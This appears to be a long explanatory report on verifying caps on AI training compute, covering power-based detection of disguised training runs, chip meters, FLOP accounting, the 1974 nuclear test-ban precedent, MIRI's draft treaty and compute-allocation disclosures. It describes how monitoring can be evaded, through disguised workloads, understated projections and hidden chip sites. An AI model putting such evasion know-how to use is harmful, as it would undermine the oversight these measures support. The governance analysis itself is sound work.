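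A 1% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A data centre that never trained anything would set off more than 1,000 false alarms a year if it were checked every five minutes, or about 105,000 times. Combining the readings from a whole day works better. Even against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the program caught at least 87% of training runs from a day's readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an honest operator checked daily would face a false alarm about once in 1,000 days.

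In small-scale training, the disguised method also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same performance. If the same held for large models, 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP of disguised training would achieve only as much as 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training.

The power readings in this study were simulated rather than taken from a working data centre. The main training run accounted for 90% of the simulated AI workload's peak power, so a smaller run in a busy data centre might be harder to spot. Other computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The method detects training but does not measure how much compute it used.

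Sensors closer to the chips have produced good results on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues describe a 2026 test by Gargiulo and Kulp, in which a probe on one chip's power cables took 10 million readings a second. It distinguished training, answering users' questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, and withstood many, but not all, attempts at disguise. In another test, by Rahman and Tajdari, readings from the chip's own monitoring system identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) is closer to what an inspector would face, because its measurements from an NVIDIA H200 chip include episodes of training hidden in work declared as running a finished model.

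### Repeated operations

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 model FLOP, but the meters in its chips show 1.5 × 10^25 hardware FLOP. The developer explains that it recalculated intermediate results to save memory.

That may be true, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Recalculating everything once adds about a third, which would bring the reading to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. The other 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP might come from steps repeated after hardware failures, or from attention, if the developer used the simple formula for its declaration. It might also be work that the developer did not declare.

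A legislature could set its cap in hardware FLOP, which a meter can measure directly. But developers short of memory would then get less training from the same allowance than developers with plenty.

Baker and colleagues suggest multiplying the declared model FLOP by an allowed ratio of hardware to model FLOP. Raising the ratio from 1 to 1.33 reduces the unexplained part of this developer's reading from a third to 11%. A generous ratio can also leave room for undeclared work. At 1.33, a developer who declared the same run but recalculated nothing would have 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP available for it. The overseer can set a fair ratio by running part of the training code on its own machines and counting the operations. A rule could also require developers to stay below a fixed ratio, but forbidding recalculation altogether would make training much less efficient.

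### What exists, and how long the rest would take

No overseer can buy any of these systems ready-made.

| | Secure counters | Guarantee processors | Sensors and accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available today | Counters that the user can reset | Chips that can encrypt data and sign evidence about the software they run | Power meters and current probes |
| Prototyped or tested | Signed certificates showing how a model was produced, in a limited form | An add-on that measures a chip's power | Recognition of training on single chips and in simulated data centres |
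| Still missing | Readings protected against tampering by the operator | A secure enclosure and a reliable way to add up records across many chips | An accurate way to convert power or chip-hours into FLOP |

Estimates of development time depend mainly on whether the new hardware can be added to existing chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that designers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all the leading AI chips. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the forefront of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that began at the start of 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Secure counters would probably take about as long, since they also require changes to the chip.

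Adding devices to existing chips would be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought developers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then retrofit it. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because much of the relevant data already passes through it. But Petrie and colleagues expect a design that could withstand a hostile government to take several years.

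Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. That now looks unrealistic. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their November 2026 paper on power draw that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters do not yet exist.

Software could arrive sooner. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on credible records of how a model was trained, using security features that some processors already have. These records might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a domestic company, which risks a fine if it is caught cheating. They would be much less convincing between rival governments, because these security features were not designed to resist an owner with unlimited physical access.

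None of the three designs has a firm price. O'Gara and colleagues think security features might add only a small percentage to the cost of a new AI chip, which is already expensive. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would regard a 1% to 2% increase as a significant burden in normal circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the idea. At $30,000 a chip, the invented cluster's chips cost $480 million, so 2% would be about $10 million and 20% would be $96 million. These figures are estimates of what developers might tolerate, and the hardware could cost more.

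Replacing chips early would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion. Outside sensors avoid that expense, but the most precise version might need one per chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The overseer would also have to pay for separate computers to repeat the declared work.

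In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart suggest using physical access to make up for the missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This would show the maximum number of chip-hours available, but not what the operator did with them.

### Trade secrets

A signed total from a secure counter reveals less than any of the alternatives, but a competitor who saw it would still learn roughly how large a training run was. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up a race between developers, who might copy one another's advances or rush for fear of being copied.

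Guarantee processors could disclose even less by combining their records inside the system and releasing only a statement that a model had used less than a certain amount of compute. The exact total, the model's design and its data would stay secret. The rule would have to be precise enough for a machine to check. If a person has to judge whether some synthetic data counts, they may need to see the detailed records.

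Compute accounting requires the most from developers. They have to provide the model's parameters, training data and code, which are among their most valuable secrets, so that the overseer can repeat parts of a run. Baker and colleagues propose doing this work in a facility where the overseer supplies and protects the computers and the developer controls everything that leaves the building. In the simplest case, the only information to leave would be a pass or fail result.

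Sensor readings can also reveal confidential information. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor that can reliably detect training may therefore also expose details of what is being trained. Baker and colleagues would keep the sensors off the internet and have inspectors read them on site, accompanied by the operator's staff, as nuclear inspectors do. Operators could also take apart a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions.

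Companies have reason to be wary of hardware that a government can read. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let government agencies listen in. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. Petrie and colleagues would publish the complete design of their system so that anyone could look for a back door. O'Gara and colleagues would publish how the meter works but let chipmakers keep the rest of the chip's design secret, which protects their business but leaves outsiders with less to inspect.

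## Predicted and measured yields under the nuclear test limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (kt). Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty was not ratified until 1990, but both governments considered themselves bound by it before then. For more than a decade, they tried to enforce the limit without being able to measure yields directly on each other's territory.

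The negotiators left the yield threshold to their leaders. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that a threshold high enough to allow a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries. The delegate expected the leaders to choose one between 100 and 300 kt.

### From seismic waves to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how American analysts converted these recordings into yields. They usually began with P waves, the first to arrive, and calculated a magnitude:

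m = log(A / T) + D

A is the size of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and D corrects for distance. After averaging the results from many stations, the analysts found the yield Y, in kilotons, from a formula of this form:

m = a + b × log Y + bias

The values of a and b came from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias term was necessary because the rock under the Soviet test sites was different. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. Evernden and Marsh (1987) also attribute the difference to variations in the crust and upper mantle.

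Seismologists compared P waves with surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, and estimated the bias at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the US government to use a larger correction, and the government raised it several times over a decade.

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kt and the true bias is 0.35. The US government kept its constants secret, but 0.8 is a reasonable value for b. An analyst who ignores the bias will attribute the extra 0.35 to a larger explosion and overestimate the yield by a factor of

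10^(0.35 / 0.8) ≈ 2.7

A lawful test would then look like a flagrant violation.

| Bias correction applied | Inferred yield of the 150 kt test |
|---|---|
| None | 411 kt |
| 0.20 | 231 kt |
| 0.30 | 173 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt |
| 0.40 | 130 kt |

Even within the range that seismologists considered likely, the choice of correction changes the inferred yield by a third.

### How wide the uncertainty was

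An error in the bias shifts the yield estimates for all Soviet tests in the same direction. Individual estimates also scatter at random. Analysts expressed the overall uncertainty as a factor. A factor of two means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

| Method for Soviet tests near 150 kt | Factor | Range around an estimate of 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
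| Seismic method in use in the mid-1980s | 2 | 75 to 300 kt |
| Several types of seismic wave combined | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 100 to 225 kt |
| Combined waves, after calibrating the test site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt |
| Cable beside the explosion | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt |

Combining several types of seismic wave makes yield estimates more precise because the waves' random errors are largely independent. In Nevada, the uncertainty factor was 1.45 for P waves alone and 1.74 and 2.13 for two other measures, but 1.33 for a weighted average of all three. Averaging cannot remove the bias, so analysts must also calibrate their formula against a recorded explosion of known yield at the site.

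In 1987 the Defense Department told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might have been as large as 300 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. If estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a 300 kt explosion has less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing an estimate of 150 kt or below, and the chance of three such estimates in a row is about 1 in 64,000. A government planning to cheat can't control the random errors in the other side's estimates, and each additional test makes an unmistakably high reading more likely. It could exploit only a systematic error, such as a bias correction it knew was too large.

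### The accusations against the Soviet Union

The Reagan administration reported to Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) had already treated Soviet violations as fact. According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, accusers claimed yields of 260 to 800 kt. With b at 0.8, an uncorrected bias of 0.19 would make a 150 kt test look like 260 kt. For it to look like 800 kt, the uncorrected bias would have to be 0.58, more than the difference between the test sites.

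The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to 150 kt, as one would expect from a country testing up to a limit.

The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion from the whole pattern of tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kt under some methods, as did about as many American ones. Measurement uncertainty makes some high readings inevitable. If a country tests 20 devices at exactly 150 kt and the uncertainty is a factor of two, there is a 92% chance that at least one will appear to be 225 kt or more.

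But the case for Soviet compliance also depended on the bias. Sykes and his colleagues calculated an average of 153 kt from the P waves of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. They used a bias of 0.35, which they chose to make the P waves agree with the surface waves. With a bias of 0.25, the average would have been about 204 kt. The Soviet offer to let Americans calibrate the test site seems to me stronger evidence of compliance, because calibration would also have exposed past violations.

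Calibration could have come much earlier. The treaty's original protocol required each side to provide geological data and the results of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted the yield estimates, and this delayed the exchange of data that could have reduced its doubts.

The American standard for adequate verification also tightened. A factor of two was good enough in 1974, but by 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for the on-site method it favoured. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties so that testing could continue. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Sykes had sat on its advisory panel, so these sources are not fully independent.

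### Slight, unintended breaches

Each country had difficulty measuring the other's tests, and neither could predict the yields of its own devices exactly. Experimental devices often released slightly more or less energy than planned, so a country that aimed for 150 kt could break the limit by accident unless it left a safety margin.

The two governments discussed this in the autumn of 1974 and the spring of 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States put the understanding on the public record when it submitted the treaty to the Senate in July 1976.

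The understanding does not define "slight". It also concerns errors in prediction, not measurement, although the other side would see the two combined. If a device planned at 150 kt released 160 kt, an observer with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 might estimate anything from 123 to 208 kt. The observer could not tell whether a high estimate came from a bad prediction, a bad measurement or cheating.

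The Office of Technology Assessment compared enforcing the 150 kt limit to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police do not issue a ticket when their radar shows 58.7, but they do above 65. By that standard, it would take an estimate of about 180 to 190 kt to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. A country could not safely test at that level, since random error might push the estimate above 200 kt. But it might risk one or two tests slightly above 150 kt and explain them as accidents.

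### Planned yield as the trigger for measurement

The on-site method that the Reagan administration wanted is called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and equipment at the surface records how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts then fit a formula to the readings:

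R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the distance in metres that the shock wave has travelled after t milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. After 1.5 milliseconds, the wave from a 150 kt explosion has travelled 18.3 metres and the wave from a 200 kt explosion 19.3 metres. A one-metre error in the cable's position can therefore change the estimate by about 50 kt, so the technicians have to survey the hole very accurately.

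The rock also affects this method's accuracy. The formula gave nearly the true yield for a 62 kt explosion in granite but only about 60% of it for a small explosion in loose sediment. The foreign team needs rock samples and site information as well as permission to install its cable.

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one nuclear explosion at its test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990.

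A new protocol, agreed that year, made on-site measurement depend on the yield that the testing country declared it was planning. If the planned yield was above 50 kt, the other side had the right to measure the explosion with a cable or seismic instruments to check whether it complied with the 150 kt limit. For smaller tests, the other side generally had to rely on its own distant seismometers.

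Because the 50 kt trigger for measurement was a third of the limit, the projection did not have to be very accurate. An unmeasured test could exceed 150 kt only if its yield was more than three times what its owner had declared. A designer would be very unlikely to make so large an error, and distant seismometers would probably expose a deliberate understatement. If errors in seismic estimates follow the usual bell curve and the uncertainty is a factor of two, a 150 kt explosion has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being estimated at 50 kt or less. The real chance could be different, because a bell curve is unreliable for such rare errors.

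### Where the comparison with AI training fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no significant known violations of the nuclear test bans, except possibly the Vela incident, a suspected secret nuclear test in 1979. It notes that Reagan's accusation predated ratification and that the concerns were later resolved. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that verification worked if neither side had much to gain from exceeding 150 kt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, mentions earlier US–Soviet test bans in a footnote to its limits on training.

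The protocol's structure would be easy to copy for training compute. Under a hypothetical cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a trigger at a third of the cap would require metering for any run projected above about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Catching a developer that understated its projection would be harder. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not the testing country cooperates, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores can be wrong by a factor of five, so they might not reveal that a run declared at a third of the cap had reached the cap. An overseer with no better outside evidence would have to set the trigger lower or inspect more sites.

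A nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second, and nobody can stop it halfway, so instruments can detect an excessive yield only afterwards. A developer can compare actual use with the plan during training and stop before reaching a cap. *Article IV*, the web version of the draft treaty's training rules from If Anyone Builds It, would let a halted run resume only with an international agency's approval. Because a developer can stop in time, an overseer has less reason to excuse an unintended breach by a developer than one by a weapons designer.

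An allowance of one or two breaches a year would also be much more generous in AI. The Soviet Union carried out about 15 nuclear explosions a year in this period, so the allowance covered a small share of its tests. A company that trains only one or two very large models a year could exceed the cap every time. Seismologists looked for patterns to distinguish systematic cheating from a few high readings, and a pattern would be harder to recognise with so few training runs.

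Successive training runs on the same model add to its total compute, so an overseer of AI training needs a running total for each model. The test ban never required such a total for a weapon, because two separate 100 kt explosions do not amount to a test of a 200 kt weapon.

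## A draft treaty that caps training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites the 1974 nuclear test limit as a precedent for capping AI training. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The coalition would cap the compute in each training run, supervise nearly all AI chips and ban research that makes training more efficient.

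### What the limits cover

| Compute in a run | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Needs a report and approval, and inspectors may monitor it | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited if it is post-training | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 2 years | 11.7 days |

The times follow MIRI's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

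A training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An inspector counts its FLOP as either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore train faster but doesn't get a larger allowance. Each 32-bit operation presumably counts as two.

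The draft does not specify whether the cap is in model FLOP or hardware FLOP, but its definition refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests that recomputation counts. Generating synthetic data apparently doesn't count, because it does not itself adjust any parameters, although samples a model produces during reinforcement learning might.

The draft also leaves unclear whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. A developer could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then do three post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would be below its own limit, but training the model would have taken 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, since each exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but the draft contains no rule for doing so.

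According to the commentary, the post-training limit is meant to prevent large changes to models that existed before the treaty, but the article covers all post-training. A developer who pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could not use another 2 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning, even though the total would be well below the cap.

### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a dangerous model might be impossible to contain afterwards. Governments can, however, limit compute in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for conservative thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when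 the driver should brake.

The cap is somewhat below the compute used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI did not consider dangerous in this sense. A run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. MIRI set the cap below the frontier partly because it expected algorithms to improve in the one or two years before a treaty could take effect.

The level of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them publicly. Governments can't recall those models, but they could use the post-training limit to stop people from improving them substantially.

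### A run planned at 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a developer in a member country wants to train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. On MIRI's assumptions, the run would take 9.4 days.

Before the run starts, the developer's government must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of total FLOP. The draft sets no deadline for the report and no formula or permitted error for the estimate. The agency's staff examine the code and data under supervision and can refuse the run if the developer does not give them enough access.

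US and Chinese inspectors then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The draft does not require them to refuse a run because its estimated compute is close to the cap, but they may.

During training, the agency may monitor the run and request copies of the partly trained model. MIRI leaves the details to an annex that it has not written. The agency can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, but the draft does not let it do so merely because a run is using more compute than planned.

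The agency would probably notice the excess, because Article VII requires continuous verification of total chip use at declared sites, with methods such as cameras, power readings and, once they exist, tamper-resistant meters in the chips. The treaty would therefore produce both a projection and something close to a metered total. But it doesn't require anyone to compare the two, and it doesn't require the developer to revise an estimate that turns out to be wrong.

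On day 7 the developer decides to train on 30% more data. The agency approves a list of small changes before each run, but the draft does not specify whether the list can include extra data. If it does, the developer only has to report the change. The run reaches the cap late on day 12, with about half a day of training left.

A government that discovers a run above the cap must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. The draft does not settle whether the developer may keep the model, which has by then received all the training the treaty allows. It also has no equivalent of the American and Soviet understanding about slight, unintended breaches. It presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, and Article XII permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action to prevent that. For an overrun of 4%, the coalition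 would more likely demand extra monitoring, which Article XI allows.

To be safe against a 30% overrun, the developer's projection should not exceed

10^24 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The safety margin is therefore 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 23% of the cap. The planned run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP leaves only 2 × 10^23 below the cap, so it is about 4% too large. Different ways of counting compute could also put the same run over the cap.

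| What happens | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The run goes as planned | 8.0 × 10^23 | Lawful |
| The developer adds 25% more data | 1.00 × 10^24 | At the cap |
| The developer adds 30% more data | 1.04 × 10^24 | Over |
| The estimate left out attention, which takes 22% of the total | 1.03 × 10^24 | Over |
| The estimate was in model FLOP, but inspectors count full recomputation | 1.07 × 10^24 | Over |

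In the last two cases the developer follows the plan exactly. An agreed formula would prevent both breaches, and negotiators could add one to the treaty long before anyone builds a secure chip meter.

Inspectors would have little time to resolve a disagreement during the run. A government that receives a formal complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would complete this run in 35 hours and would reach the cap nine hours later if it kept training.

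### Runs that nobody declares

No projection exists for a secret run, so the draft is meant to keep chips out of secret projects. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The US rule on rented chips requires a licence at about 47 times that capacity. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected.

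The owner of an undeclared group of 16 chips could train a model with 10^22 FLOP in a week, but would need two years to reach the cap. Someone who secretly linked ten such groups could reach it in 73 days, if the chips worked as efficiently over slow connections. The draft bans both linking groups in this way and research on training methods for scattered chips.

Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, for instance to run existing models. Governments would register every large group of chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified that they were destroyed. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. MIRI considers this feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese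 manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors.

Existing chips are harder to find. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Its timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest groups of chips that the treaty covers, although Article V gives governments only 120 days. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in 12 days and perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

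A country that suspects a hidden site can request an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious flaw because they are the two countries most able to run a large secret project. A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and both would continue to use satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

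### How Miotti and Plan A would count

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before MIRI did. It also set a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to follow safety regulations. Miotti's treaty would prohibit possessing or using models above the cap, whereas MIRI's would let people continue using existing ones.

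Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly in shorter formats, so a literal reading excludes most of their computation. If an overseer instead converts by length, four 8-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, and a developer could perform 4 × 10^24 8-bit operations before reaching the cap. DeepSeek-V3, trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, might therefore be lawful under Miotti's cap, though it used more than three times the FLOP that MIRI's cap allows.

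Under Miotti's treaty, governments would report where their large concentrations of chips are, but developers would not have to file a compute estimate for each run. Each government would develop and test plans for stopping a run just before or immediately after it crosses the cap. Stopping a run that close to the cap would require a meter, or at least a reliable running count of the compute used.

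*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its writers recommend it as a plan. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman describes declarations and hardware retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute.

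Both figures are shares of the world's computing hardware, so they could not show whether a particular run had exceeded a cap. If the world had chips equal to 10 million H100s, the untracked 1.5% would equal 150,000, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. MIRI argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A small untracked share is easier to accept if the aim is to keep secret projects far behind supervised ones, as long as the supervised data centres keep growing.

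### Better algorithms below a fixed cap

Under a fixed cap on FLOP, developers can still train more capable models over time. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run at the cap could achieve what initially required 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and after five years, what initially required 2.4 × 10^26. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap below 8 × 10^23 FLOP in less than three months, which would make the invented run unlawful.

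Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in compute. The law firm Cravath (2026) warns that more efficient training may undermine FLOP thresholds in existing laws.

MIRI's proposal would have governments prohibit research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, and inspectors would reject new techniques in any run above 10^22 FLOP. In an emergency, the head of the agency could also immediately lower the cap for 30 days. Miotti relies on a review of the cap at least once a year, which would allow the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute between reviews.

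The research ban is weakest below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval. The owner of 16 H100s could do 50 runs of that size in a year, and researchers first show that many new ideas work in small experiments. MIRI would add interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, but it concedes that a ban is hard to verify when a project needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

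Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether Plan A does enough. One wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods, because a published discovery might let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and a third estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a compute limit also slows the research that would undermine the limit. The project objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

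### A cap nobody can derive

MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms available when the treaty begins, or with 10^22 FLOP using algorithms improved by later illicit research. One reader commented that 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, so no treaty could enforce a limit that low.

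Other critics can fairly object that the cap is too strict. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties begin and a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 500 times the cap to train Grok 4, and no catastrophe followed. MIRI answers that frontier models already seem close to some dangerous abilities, and that a cap set too high could do far more harm than one set too low. This supports caution but does not justify choosing 10^24 over, say, 10^25.

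If nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much training compute is dangerous, a 30% overrun hardly changes the risk. The exact count matters mainly because two governments that distrust each other need a limit both can recognise. To leave room for such an overrun, they could refuse any plan above 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. They would lose little by doing this, since the cap is only a rough guess.

### Whether states would let inspectors in

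Under the draft, governments would accept foreign inspectors in their data centres and open their companies' training code and data to an international agency. The agency would have to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A French or Indian developer would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets, even with rules against copying data on site.

MIRI cites as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and START I, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 1994. Inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in START I's first few years. Under the draft treaty, military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But if the draft treaty's agency could not verify how chips were being used, their owner would have to switch them off.

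Friedman argues that even good monitoring requires a great deal of trust. Under Plan A, each government would have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment and the people who interpret the evidence, and believe that inspectors were not spying. He adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change. The same is true under MIRI's draft, which requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, though a country determined to leave would probably refuse.

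In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more hopeful about agreements in general. He expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, but thinks research now could reduce the cost and security risks of verification. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, one of the draft's writers acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

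MIRI also accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for its treaty. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, suggests that a crisis or public pressure could change this quickly, and also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would begin by tracking their own chips and sharing limited information, then notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits and test verification together. The early notifications would require no foreign inspectors. If both governments saved them, inspectors could later compare the projected compute with actual use and set a safety margin based on that evidence.

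## Caps on the share of compute a company spends on research

MIRI's treaty would limit each training run, so a government would need a compute estimate for every large run. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes into making its AI more capable. The company would log all the work on its chips, so nobody would have to predict the size of a run. It would then publish how it had divided the total, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The project calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD).

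### From job logs to a published report

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a process that starts with a database of every workload on a company's chips, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for research also link to the code, datasets and any AI agents the job started. In a sample log, one research job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Entries for customer requests show whether the request later feeds into training, and they include a transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep any data.

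The company then converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion ratio can change research's measured share. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers on 200,000 A100s. If it compares the chips by peak speed, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, and research takes 61% of its compute. If it instead counts an A100 as half an H100, because the older chip does relatively well at serving customers, research takes 50%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their ratios.

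Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads by whether they contribute to the company's AI capabilities. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks it has not yet switched on. It then publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

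### What a 15% cap would require

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% for customer requests that it later uses for training, so the capabilities total is 66%. They also show the company after it has cut that total to 20%. The last column below extends their example to a 15% cap, dividing the freed compute in the same proportions.

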